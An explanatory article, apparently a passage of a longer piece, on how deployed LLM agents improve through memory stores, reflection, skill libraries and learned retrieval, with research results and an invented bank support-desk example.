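# How deployed LLM agents learn without weight updates: memory, demonstration, human review and consolidation

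## What does it mean for an agent to learn when its weights never change?

Continual learning is the process by which an LLM agent gets better at its work after release, through its own experience of that work. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token, or small piece of text, at a time. An agent is an LLM that can run commands, open files and call other programs. It reads the results and chooses the next step, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Companies now keep agents working for long periods on a single codebase, database or office suite. A person in that job would learn its quirks within weeks, but most agents can do so only through notes, because use does not change the model inside them.

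### Why a released model starts from zero

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the others. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them gradually until the outputs are useful. After release, the weights normally stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The developer updates them centrally every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, points to one exception, the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor, which keeps training on user feedback. That training improves one model for all users, and no single agent learns from its own work.

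A model can use only its weights and its context window, which holds the text it can read at one time. In an agent, that text includes the instructions, the conversation, the files the agent has opened and the results of its commands. The window has a fixed size, and models recall its contents less accurately as it fills, an effect known as context rot.

The harness is the program that runs around the model. It supplies the tools, loads text into the context window, carries out the model's commands and feeds back the results. Some researchers define the term more broadly. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) uses it for everything around the model, including standing instructions, stored memory and the skill library.

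A session is one run of an agent, and it starts with a fresh context window. Suppose a coding agent spends twenty minutes finding out that a project's tests fail unless a local database is running. The discovery stays in the window for the rest of that session, and the agent acts on it. The next morning, a new session starts without that information, and the tests fail again. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The harness may well have saved a transcript, the raw record of the session, but the transcript doesn't help until something puts the relevant part in the model's context window.

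Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses plain files to carry information from one session to the next. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that people write instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, while the agent separately keeps its own notes, such as build commands and debugging insights. The harness loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, along with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes. Files like these are a simple memory store that sits outside the model and outlasts the session. A single entry in the store, such as "start the database before running the tests", is a lesson. A stored procedure for a whole kind of task, written as instructions, code or both, is a skill.

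### Two things that can change

Researchers describe an agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write the policy of an LLM agent with two inputs. In slightly simplified notation:

π(a | c; θ)

Here a is an action, c is the context and θ (theta) stands for all the weights. Experience can therefore affect later behaviour through training, which changes θ, or through new text, which changes c and so the probabilities of actions without changing any weights. Text in the context is available immediately for the next task, but it uses limited space in the context window. Changed weights use none of that space, but producing them takes substantial resources.

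The formula describes a single moment. To describe learning, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a benchmark of professional tasks, adds time:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The letter s stands for whatever the agent keeps outside its weights: memories, skills and other saved state. The letter e is the experience on hand, for instance a record of commands and their results together with any score or correction, and U is the procedure that turns old state and new experience into new state. Note that s and c are different things. A store can hold thousands of entries, and the harness brings only some of them into the window. When U changes just one half of the pair, the two ways of learning look like this:

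| | Learning in the weights | Learning in the memory store |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | (θₙ, sₙ) → (θₙ₊₁, sₙ) | (θₙ, sₙ) → (θₙ, sₙ₊₁) |
| The database example | Training shifts many weights slightly, so that starting the database first becomes likelier | The agent adds one line to a file |
| Route to the next session | The changed weights are the model from then on | The harness has to place the line in the context window |

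How much a fixed model can gain from that one line depends on two probabilities, which *Memento-Skills* (2026), the description of an agent that learns by rewriting its own skill files, combines in one equation. With the letters changed to fit the ones above, it reads:

P(a | x, M) = Σₘ μ(m | x, M) · p(a | x, m)

The agent is in situation x with a memory M. The term μ is the probability that the search picks entry m from the memory, and p is the probability that the frozen model takes action a after reading that entry. The sum runs over all entries. In an invented example, the model starts the database 20% of the time without a useful note and 90% of the time after reading the lesson. If the search finds the lesson three times out of four, the agent starts the database with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 73%, even though the model p has not changed. The figure stays at 20%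 if the search never finds the lesson, or if the model reads it and ignores it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that a change in the memory is no evidence of learning until later behaviour changes with it.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Updating an agent's weights after every task can cause catastrophic forgetting, the substantial loss of old abilities through later training. Research in 1989 showed that when networks learned one task after another, new training could overwrite what they had learned earlier.

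It happens because the same weights serve many abilities at once. Training measures the error on a task as a number, the loss, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Write g for the direction in which the loss on the new task rises fastest (its gradient), h for the same direction on an old task, and η for the size of the step. The update is

θ′ = θ − ηg

and the loss on the old task changes by roughly −η(h · g). If g and h are at right angles, the product h · g is zero and the old task hardly notices. If they point partly in opposite directions, the product is negative and the old loss goes up. Nothing in the update guards against this, since the old task plays no part in computing g. Developers reduce the damage by mixing old material into the new training data, which is one reason why an update is a project and not something to run after each conversation.

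An agent that learns by writing to a file doesn't change its weights θ, so it cannot forget by overwriting them. But as its store grows, an old entry may rank so low in the search results that the agent never sees it again, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. The entry is intact and somebody could bring it back into use, whereas no copy of an overwritten ability remains unless the developer kept the old weights. An agent can also lose text that drops out of a full context window, which doesn't change the weights either.

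### What counts as continual learning

On a common informal definition, an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, that is, while people are using it. This is close to a yes-or-no matter, and a coding agent with a notes file already passes. Being good at it is a matter of degree, with three criteria:

- the agent undergoes such updates constantly, not once in a while;
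- it gains useful knowledge and abilities from them efficiently, without needing a great deal of experience for each;
- it does not catastrophically forget what it could do before.

*Continual Learning Exam* specifies in its definition that updates should improve later performance and preserve useful earlier abilities. This stricter definition seems better for judging products, because an agent that fills a file with useless notes would meet a definition that required only persistent updates.

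Five parts of an agent can take such an update. The first is the weights. The second is the context window, if a session runs long enough for its history to matter. The third is the memory bank, which stores text, or sometimes the model's internal activations, until the harness retrieves them. The fourth is the scaffold, the part of the harness that controls when to call the model and how to divide up a task, which an agent or an engineer can rewrite. The fifth is the set of tools, which changes when, for example, an agent writes a script for a recurring chore and keeps it. These categories overlap, since a skill that contains code is both a memory and a tool. Many researchers expect capable agents to combine several kinds of update, with weight updates probably necessary for some kinds of learning.

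Four of the five leave the weights unchanged, and research has moved in their direction. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), weights are still the standard place for learned abilities, but these abilities increasingly accumulate outside the weights, in forms that people can read and edit. Being able to read what an agent has learned also matters for safety, because an agent that changes after release is no longer quite the agent its developer tested.

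### Static retrieval, in-context learning and compaction

Memory is often confused with several related concepts, so *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, compares them in detail.

Many assistants search a handbook or the web before they answer and paste what they find into the context window. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2020. In static retrieval, the agent adds nothing to the collection, so later searches cover the same documents regardless of the mistakes it has made. A memory store may use the same search software, but its contents change with the agent's experience.

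In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples or events in its context window. OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated it on a broad scale in 2020, and it lets the coding agent avoid repeating its database mistake five minutes later. Unless something saves what the model learned, it is lost when the session ends. Mirtaheri and colleagues use the term more broadly, applying it to a system that saves transcripts of earlier attempts and replays them in later tasks. Because the transcripts outlast each attempt, that system has a simple memory store. Every memory system relies on in-context learning when it uses a note, because the note can affect a model with frozen weights only through the context window.

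Compaction is the easiest technique to mistake for memory. When a conversation nears the limit of the window, the harness has a model summarise it, then continues from the summary. *Context engineering*, an Anthropic tutorial by Isabella He (2026), shows the difference between compaction and memory with a research agent that reads eight reviews of animals and other organisms used to study ageing. The reviews total about 329,000 tokens, more than the agent's window can comfortably hold. Compaction lets the agent keep working within the session. A related technique deletes old search results and file contents that the agent could fetch again. But if the agent learns on Monday that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, at four to six months, it has to write that to storage that outlasts the session in order to build on it on Tuesday.

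A summary also loses detail, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that nobody can know in advance which details later steps will need. The harness can recover lost details only if it keeps the full transcript elsewhere. If it saves the summary and loads it into the next session, compaction becomes a crude form of memory.

### The loop

An agent that learns this way works in a loop. It attempts a task using the model, its tools and whatever notes the harness has loaded, then saves the transcript or extracts a lesson or skill from it. A person can supply the experience instead by demonstrating the task. When a related task arrives, the harness finds the lesson and puts it in the context window, and the agent reuses it, as when our coding agent starts the database first.

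After some months the store may contain four versions of the database lesson, one of them out of date. Consolidation merges, corrects, generalises or deletes such entries. It works on what the agent keeps across sessions, whereas compaction works on the conversation in progress. Whenever the store is about to change, a person can review the proposed entry, or a test can check it, before the agent may rely on it. *Memento-Skills* uses an automatic test and restores the old version of a skill if the new one fails. Real systems often leave out a stage, and many have no human review.

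A developer can sometimes move lessons that have proved useful from the notes into the model's weights, by training the model to behave without the notes as it did with them. This frees space in the context window but brings back the risk that training makes the model forget things it already knew.

Writers on AI often compare this arrangement to the 1995 account of the brain by James McClelland and colleagues, in which the hippocampus stores single episodes quickly and the neocortex learns general patterns slowly. This is only an analogy, and it is not evidence that a text file and a training run will do the same job as the brain's fast and slow memory systems.

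## How does an agent turn a finished task into a stored lesson?

Writing a lesson takes up to six steps. The harness collects the transcript, and a person, a program or the agent itself supplies feedback on the outcome. A language model then analyzes what went right or wrong and drafts a lesson. A person or a test may check the draft before the harness stores it.

Consider an invented case. A bank has put an AI agent on its support desk, and one morning's transcript, much shortened, runs like this:

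1. A customer reports a stolen debit card, and the agent confirms the customer's identity.
2. The agent orders a replacement, giving "stolen" as the reason. The bank's system rejects the order with the message "invalid card status".
3. The agent places the same order twice more and gets the same message.
4. The agent apologises, explains that it can't send a new card and closes the case. The thief can still use the old one.

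The agent should have frozen the old card before ordering a new one. This isn't explicit in the transcript, so the agent can learn it only if the later steps go well.

### The six steps

Collecting the transcript is the easy part. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that stay idle until an event, such as a customer's message, activates them. At the end of each stretch of work, the agent saves information about what happened. In the bank's case, the transcript includes all three rejected orders, which the agent's own summary of the morning might leave out.

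Some feedback is already in the transcript, such as a bank's error message. Other feedback may come from a program that inspects the result, or from a colleague who reads the case days later. Reflection is usually another call to a language model, often the same one, with the transcript and feedback in its context window and an instruction to explain the outcome. The same call can also draft the lesson. The harness can then test the lesson by running the task again with it in place, or hold the draft until a person has read it.

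To store the lesson, the agent can create a new file or correct an old one, and Anthropic's *Memory tool* allows both.

An agent can take notes before a task ends. On a job that lasts thousands of steps it has to, so it must guess what will matter before it knows the outcome.

### How much the feedback reveals

Feedback varies in how much of the diagnosis it leaves to the agent. This is what the bank's agent might get, from the least informative kind to the most:

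| Feedback | What the agent has to go on | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement | Its reading of the transcript, which may blame an outage | Whether it failed at all |
| A pass-or-fail verdict | "Failed" | Which step was wrong |
| A written critique | "The old card was still active when you ordered the new one" | What to do instead |
| A full correction | Confirm identity, freeze the card, order the replacement | When the same steps apply again |

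A programming experiment shows the risk of relying on the first kind. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on the 50 hardest problems in a Rust coding benchmark. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in a single attempt. When it had to reflect on its code and revise it without running any tests, it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell which programs already worked and damaged some of them. It solved 60% when it ran tests it had written itself but skipped the written reflection, and 68% when it did both. With only 50 problems, each eight-point difference amounts to four programs, so these results are only suggestive.

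Verdicts can also be wrong. On a different set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed GPT-4's own tests were incorrect, and the agent stopped working on them too early. It scored 77%, below the 80% that GPT-4 scored without the method. On HumanEval, a similar Python benchmark where only about 1% of passing programs were wrong, the same method raised the score from 80% to 91%.

Weak feedback does less harm in some settings. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a model to judge whether an agent had completed tasks on a shopping website, and the judge was right 72.7% of the time. In simulations, the agent's success rate was similar with judges of 70% to 90% accuracy, and highest with a perfect judge. One likely reason weak feedback did less harm here is that a mistaken judgement added a doubtful note to a collection, which a later session could ignore, whereas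 in the Rust experiment it led the agent to rewrite a working program.

Even an agent that receives a full correction has to work out the lesson itself. In an experiment from Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), Claude models answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, the model saw the correct one and could write a note for later questions, which all began in fresh sessions. The correct answer shows that a query went wrong but not why, so the model has to form a hypothesis about the cause, test it and turn the result into a rule.

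机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese press account of these experiments, describes how far successive models got. Sonnet 4.6 reached the hypothesis stage and left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 kept one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the process, and most of its entries gave a rule and the grounds for believing it. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes before answering and to test its hypotheses explicitly nearly doubled its score. Some of that gain must have come from the reading alone, since without the instruction it opened its notes before answering less than half the time.

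### Self-criticism and code

Researchers have tried several forms for the lesson itself, and the early methods still shape current systems. Reflexion, from 2023, stores criticism that the agent writes about its own failure:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a model, a test or a simple rule, such as counting the attempt as a failure after 30 actions.
3. If the attempt failed, a model reads the transcript and the score, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try next.
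4. The account goes into a memory that holds at most three such texts, and the agent tries the same task again.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, an agent that wrote reflections on its failed attempts completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds, about 22 percentage points more than the same agent without reflection. In a separate test on encyclopedia questions, written reflection added 8 percentage points beyond what the agent gained from seeing its latest failed attempt.

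In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on the first desk and picked up the mug, but then went to the second desk and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. Its reflection concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and mentioned that the lamp was on the first desk. On the retry, the agent went to the first desk, still took the mug first, turned on the lamp and succeeded. The diagnosis about the order was irrelevant. The reflection helped because it gave the lamp's location, which is useless in any other room.

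Reflexion therefore helps mainly with retries, and even then it doesn't always help. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful. A small open model, starchat-beta, gained nothing from the method on Python problems. Engineers still use Reflexion, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) reports an implementation with the same limit of three reflections.

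*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft and stores what it learns as programs. GPT-4 writes a short program for each job, such as crafting a stone shovel. The program runs in the game, and GPT-4 receives any error messages along with reports from the game, for instance that an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots. A second GPT-4 instance then judges whether the job is done and, if it isn't, suggests how to complete it. The first instance revises the program for up to four rounds. Only a program that the second instance accepts enters the skill library, where it is indexed by a description of its purpose and later programs can call it.

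Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. The library doesn't account for the whole difference, because Voyager also had a component that proposed suitable next goals. A narrower test compared Voyager with and without the library on making a diamond pickaxe in a new world, starting with an empty inventory. The full agent succeeded in all three attempts, after 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three and took 36 rounds. The skills also helped another agent. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, failed all four of the new tasks on its own, but with Voyager's library it completed three of them at least once.

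Code has one clear advantage over prose as a form of memory: the harness can run it before storing it. But many lessons, such as "The customer on this account prefers to be phoned", aren't procedures, so there is nothing to run.

### Rules, workflows and strategies

To help with tasks the agent has never seen, a lesson has to leave out the details of the attempt that produced it. ExpeL, another method from 2023, does this by comparing attempts. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, set out the procedure as follows:

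1. The agent works through a set of training tasks, retrying its failures in the manner of Reflexion, and keeps every transcript.
2. A model compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task. It also looks for habits that successes on different tasks have in common.
3. After each comparison the model edits a list of rules. It can add a rule, reword one, vote for one or vote against one. A new rule starts with a count of two, a rewording or a vote in favour adds one, and a vote against subtracts one. A rule whose count reaches zero disappears.
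4. On a new task the agent sees the whole list, plus the most similar successful transcripts.

The voting protects the list against a single misleading transcript, since even a successful attempt may contain pointless steps. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, ExpeL raised the share of correct answers from 28% to 39%. On the chores in ALFWorld, it raised the success rate from 40% to 59%. The rules helped more with the questions, while the old transcripts helped more with the chores, which require exact actions.

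ExpeL seems to work because it compares failed attempts with successful ones. When Zhao and colleagues also fed Reflexion-style self-criticism into the rule-writing step, the HotpotQA score dropped to 29%, barely above that of the agent without any memory. They suspect that some of the reflections contained invented explanations, which then ended up in the rules. The agent scored 32% with rules that people wrote after studying its mistakes, and the same with rules written by a weaker model. In the bank's case, ExpeL would put the failed transcript next to one in which the agent froze the card and the order went through, making the difference easy to see.

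*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that stores routines. In the version that learns as it works, which was tested on websites, a model judges each finished attempt and discards the failures. From each success, it extracts a reusable sequence of steps and replaces the specific details with placeholders, so an order for dry cat food yields a routine for finding any product. The routine goes into the agent's memory before the next task begins. Later routines can build on earlier ones. For example, a routine for finding a place on a map became the first half of a routine for finding the place's postal code.

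On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites that include a shop and a discussion forum, GPT-4 completed 35.5% of tasks using the method. The best earlier agent without site-specific help from people had completed 23.5%. Newer models have benefited less. When Ouyang and colleagues tested the same method on most of WebArena, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 40.5% to 44.1% and slightly lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Their result calls for some caution because they were promoting a rival method, but it is also plausible that later models gain less because they already know how to do things like search a shop.

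ReasoningBank stores strategies, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. Before a task, the agent searches the store for relevant entries. Afterwards, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, extracts what worked from a success or a warning from a failure, and adds several new entries without checking them against the old ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReasoningBank raised the WebArena success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and cut the average number of steps per task from 9.7 to 8.3. Most of the team behind ReasoningBank works at Google, which makes Gemini, but the success rate also rose with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 4.6 percentage points.

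ReasoningBank's main novelty is that it also learns from failures. On the shopping tasks, it scored 46.5% when it learned from successes alone and 49.7% when it learned from both. Agent Workflow Memory fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when the researchers added failed attempts to its store. An agent that follows a routine copied from a failed attempt is likely to fail again, whereas advice can describe the mistake and warn against it. The stolen-card transcript would add nothing to a store of successful routines until a later session happened to get the order right.

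Ouyang and colleagues also had the agent attempt each shopping task five times and write its lessons by comparing the attempts, much as ExpeL does. The success rate of a single attempt then rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. Making five attempts is feasible in a test environment but not while a real customer is waiting.

These forms also differ in how fast the store grows. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) notes that a workflow library grows with the variety of routines and stays compact, while ReasoningBank's store grows quickly with experience and uses many more tokens. ReasoningBank, the workflow method and ACE, a 2025 system that keeps its lessons in an evolving playbook, all update their memory after every task.

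### A bad lesson and a good one

Suppose a supervisor at the invented bank tells the agent that the old card was still active, and the agent writes:

> Always freeze the card before ordering a replacement.

The sentence would have fixed the morning's case, but it leaves out that the lesson was about theft. It would therefore also lead the agent to freeze the card of every customer whose card is cracked or about to expire, leaving them unable to use it while they wait for the new one. The bank has no such rule for damaged cards.

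Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, identify this as one of the ways in which memory goes wrong: in making a lesson more general, a model can strip out the conditions under which it holds, and the lesson then interferes with neighbouring tasks. A better entry keeps the condition, the action and the source apart:

| Part | Entry |
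|---|---|
| Condition | The customer reports the card stolen, and the card is still active |
| Action | Freeze the card, confirm that its status has changed, then order the replacement |
| Source | Session of 3 March: three orders rejected with "invalid card status". Supervisor's comment the same day. In the test system, the order went through after a freeze |

The condition covers only stolen cards because the agent has seen only one case, and it was a theft. Lost cards may well need the same treatment, and the agent can widen the entry when one comes up or when it finds the bank's written policy. The action includes a way to tell whether it worked. An entry such as "be careful with replacement orders" would also be true, but it wouldn't tell the agent what to do differently in the next session.

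A lesson's source is easy to leave out because it doesn't help the agent with the next customer. It becomes useful when the bank changes its software and somebody wants to know which lessons depended on the old version. The audit log in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* automatically records which agent and session a memory came from. A log like this can't show whether the lesson is based on a test or a guess, so the entry itself has to include that.

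### What is worth writing down

In one of its November 2026 experiments, Anthropic compared how two models took notes while playing *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game in which the player earns badges by winning set battles. Each model could save files in a folder. 机器之心 reports that by about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, while Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a top-level summary file, and four badges.

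Sonnet 3.7 recorded nearly everything, with a file for each battle, each item it picked up and each character it met. The notes kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its time on them. Around the 10,000th step it started its fourth "main" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

Fable 5 wrote down what it would otherwise have had to work out again and left out anything the screen displays on every turn, such as the player's money and position. The summary file held its current goal, its plans for the next big battles and its own rules for using the memory. One folder contained routes and the other contained tactics. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, draws the same conclusion for companies and would prioritize verified fixes and hard-won lessons over conversation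 histories. The bank's agent, for example, can look up a customer's balance with one query, so it doesn't need to store it, but the order in which to freeze and replace a stolen card is worth storing because the agent learned it by failing a case.

The comparison can't show how much the notes contributed. Fable 5 is far more capable than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have won more badges without any notes, and good notes may be a sign of ability as much as a cause of progress. Isolating the effect of the notes would require giving the same model each folder in separate runs. An earlier Anthropic comparison, summarised by the blogger qingze in *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, has the same weakness. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town, while Opus 4.6 had ten files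 and three badges. This comparison does suggest that the number of files isn't what matters, since 31 is a manageable number.

Even Fable 5's notes contain a doubtful lesson. After seven balls in a row failed to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, the model changed the timing of its button presses and caught it at once. It recorded the new timing as a rule to follow whenever three or more balls fail. Catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so one success is very weak evidence that the timing helped. ExpeL's voting, or a few more throws, might have removed the rule.

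Tests that keep the model the same and change its instructions give better evidence on what to record. In the database experiment, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 clearly benefited from memory when given only general guidance that a memory folder was available. When Anthropic told them to record only failures, both lost most of that benefit. An agent that follows this instruction doesn't keep the answers it has confirmed. The finding is consistent with the ReasoningBank result that using both successes and failures works better than using successes alone. Anthropic now briefly instructs its newest models to write a note when someone asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping, and leaves the rest to their judgement.

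Raw transcripts may also be worth keeping. In most of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, agents that reread records of past attempts did about as well as agents that used lessons. A transcript is too long to load for every customer, but it preserves details that the lesson leaves out. If the bank's agent later handles a card that was lost rather than stolen, it can't tell from the short entry what to do, but it can at least see in the 3 March transcript that the rejected orders gave "stolen" as the reason.

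## How does a stored lesson reach the next task?

Suppose the bank's agent has saved its entry on stolen cards, and the next morning another customer reports a theft. The harness can load the entry at the start of every session, or search the store when the customer's message arrives. The agent can also choose to search the store itself. Many products combine these methods.

### Loading and searching

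Loading a lesson into every session is the most reliable method, because nobody has to judge whether the lesson is relevant. It also fills the context window with text that most sessions don't need, so products limit how much they load. Claude Code applies its limit of 200 lines or 25 kilobytes to MEMORY.md, an index that the agent keeps with one line for each memory. According to Anthropic's documentation, the details are in separate topic files, such as feedback_testing.md, which the agent opens with its ordinary file tools when needed.

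If the agent adds a 201st line, the file keeps it but the next session starts without it. The harness then returns an error with an instruction to shorten the index. Claude Code's own notes stay on one machine, so a cloud session doesn't have what the agent learned on a laptop. Most helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job don't receive its notes either.

When the harness searches, it typically uses the new task as a query and pastes the best-matching entries into the context window. Keyword search scores an entry by the words it shares with the query. Embedding search uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. It may match "Someone took my wallet" with "card reported stolen", even though they share no words. Some searches don't measure similarity. For example, a Claude Code user can attach a rule to a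 folder, and the harness loads the rule when the agent reads a file in that folder.

The agent decides for itself when to use a skill. In the design Anthropic's engineers describe, the harness loads only the name and description of each installed skill at startup. If a skill seems relevant, the agent reads the full instructions from its SKILL.md file. The same folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference material, according to *what are skills* in the Agent Skills documentation. The bank's agent could therefore have a description such as "replace a lost, stolen or damaged card" in every session, and open several pages of procedure only when a customer needs a card.

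This saves a lot of space, but the agent has to choose from the description alone, so it may never open a skill described as "card procedures, version 2". It also may not look at all. In Anthropic's database experiment, Sonnet 4.6 opened its notes less than half the time unless its instructions told it to.

### Memento: learning which case to retrieve

Searching by similarity assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to learn from an agent's results which memories help it. The agent answers research questions using web search and other tools. One language model plans the work and another carries it out. After each question, the system stores a case containing the question, the plan and whether the answer was right. It keeps failures as well as successes. For a new question, it retrieves some cases and adds them to the planning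 model's context.

The same equation describes the agent's policy in Memento, the predecessor of Memento-Skills. The probability of an action is the sum, over all stored cases c in the memory M, of the probability μ of retrieving c times the probability p that the model takes that action after reading c. The agent can learn by changing only μ, the retrieval policy.

Suppose the bank's store holds two cases. In one, the agent froze a stolen card before replacing it, and a model that reads this case handles a new theft correctly 90% of the time. In the other, the agent replaced a cracked card without a freeze, and a model that reads it succeeds only 30% of the time. If the search picks each case half the time, the success rate is

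0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

If the search learns to pick the theft case 80% of the time, the rate becomes

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The agent now succeeds 18 percentage points more often, with the same language model and the same two cases.

To learn μ, Zhou and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its choices according to the rewards they bring. Let Q(x, c) be the reward to expect from reading case c in situation x. A system that always took the case with the highest Q might never find out that another one was better, so the method adds a bonus for variety. The best retrieval policy then takes this form, slightly simplified:

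μ(c | x, M) = exp(Q(x, c)/α) / Σ_c′ exp(Q(x, c′)/α)

The number α sets the size of the bonus. While the two cases in the bank have equal Q values, the system picks each half the time. Once it has learned that the values are 0.9 and 0.3, an α of 0.43 gives the 80/20 split. With a smaller α, it would pick the theft case even more often.

The working system is simpler. It treats each planning decision as a single step, so Q becomes the probability that the answer will be right. A small neural network learns to estimate this probability from earlier questions, the cases retrieved for them and the results, and the harness retrieves the cases with the highest estimates. Training changes this network's weights but not the language model's. A second version of Memento retrieves cases by similarity instead, without the network.

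Memento's best-known result is on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can take up to 50 steps of browsing, reading files and calculating. It scored 87.88% on the validation questions, the top result on the public leaderboard in June 2025. That figure is generous because the agent went through the same questions three times, storing cases as it went, and had three chances at each. With one attempt per question, it scored 70.91%. On the separate test questions, where it could use only cases from the validation set, it scored 79.40%. All these scores also reflect the agent's tools and planning method, so they don't isolate the effect of memory.

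Comparisons with the memory switched on and off are more useful. On seven collections of factual questions, a grading model accepted 72.2% of the agent's answers without cases, 77.9% with one retrieved case and 78.5% with four. To test the agent on unfamiliar tasks, Zhou and colleagues filled the memory from four of the collections and used the other three for testing. The cases improved scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. The new questions differed in style and subject, but they were still factual questions to research on the web, so this is transfer between similar kinds of task.

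One of the paper's learning curves is less favourable to the memory. Over five passes through the questions, accuracy rose from 80.46% to 85.44% with learned retrieval and from 78.65% to 84.47% without any cases. The memory's advantage shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0, and most of the improvement must have another cause, perhaps the repeated attempts.

### JitRL: changing the model's scores

Memento gives the model a case to read and depends on the model to draw the right conclusion. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the National University of Singapore, presents JitRL, a method that avoids this dependence. A language model gives each possible next action a score, or logit, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. JitRL uses past experience to adjust those scores just before the agent acts, so it doesn't need to put the memories into the context window.

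After each attempt, a language model rates every step, on a scale from −3 to +3 in the web tasks. JitRL stores the situation, the action and the return, which is the sum of the ratings from that step onwards, with later steps counting for less. When a similar situation comes up, it works as follows:

1. It retrieves the most similar past situations.
2. It averages all their returns. This is V, the value of being in such a situation.
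3. For each action, it averages the returns of the entries in which the agent took that action. This is Q, the value of the action.
4. It subtracts to get the action's advantage, A = Q − V, and scales the advantages so that the largest has size 1.
5. It adds the result to the model's score z, with β setting the strength of the change: z′ = z + βA.

Suppose the bank's agent finds four earlier moments when a customer had reported a stolen card. Twice it froze the card first, with a return of 3 each time. Twice it ordered the replacement at once, with returns of 0 and −2. V, the average of all four returns, is 1. Q, the average for each action, is 3 for freezing and −1 for ordering, so their advantages are 2 and −2, which scale to +1 and −1. If the model's own scores put ordering one point above freezing, the agent would order the replacement first 73% of the time without the adjustment. With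 β at 1, the adjustment puts freezing one point ahead, and the agent freezes the card first 73% of the time.

A similar reversal happened on a shop's administration site in WebArena. When the task was to find customer reviews, the model scored the "Catalog" menu higher (0.90) than "Marketing" (0.70). The reviews are under "Marketing", and JitRL lowered the score for "Catalog" to 0.40 and raised the score for "Marketing" to 1.40.

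When Li and colleagues put the same retrieved memories into the prompt instead of using JitRL to change the scores, the success rate fell from 52.3% to 48.4% on the administration site and from 57.6% to 54.6% on the discussion forum. So some of the benefit of a memory is lost when it is put in the prompt. Over all the WebArena sites, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 51.4% of tasks at the fifth attempt with JitRL and 36.3% without memory. Much of that gain may come from retrying the same task. When the agent could use only memories of other tasks, the gain over no memory ranged from 1.5 points on a code-hosting site to 18.6 on the forum.

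JitRL needs access to the model's scores, which many commercial models don't provide. For those models, Li and colleagues ask the model to state its confidence in each action as a number, then adjust that number.

The paper contains two kinds of proof. One shows that adding βA to the scores is the exact solution to a trade-off between choosing actions with a high advantage and staying close to the model's original behaviour:

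maximise E[A] − (1/β) · KL(π′ ‖ π)

Here E[A] is the average advantage under the new policy π′, and KL measures how far π′ departs from the original policy π. This is true whatever the estimates of A are, including bad ones. The other proof shows that the estimates approach the true advantages over time, and it assumes a good deal more:

- similar situations have similar values, and small changes in the policy change those values only slightly;
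- errors in the returns average out to zero;
- the store grows without limit and covers the situations the agent meets, and the number of retrieved entries grows too, but more slowly than the store;
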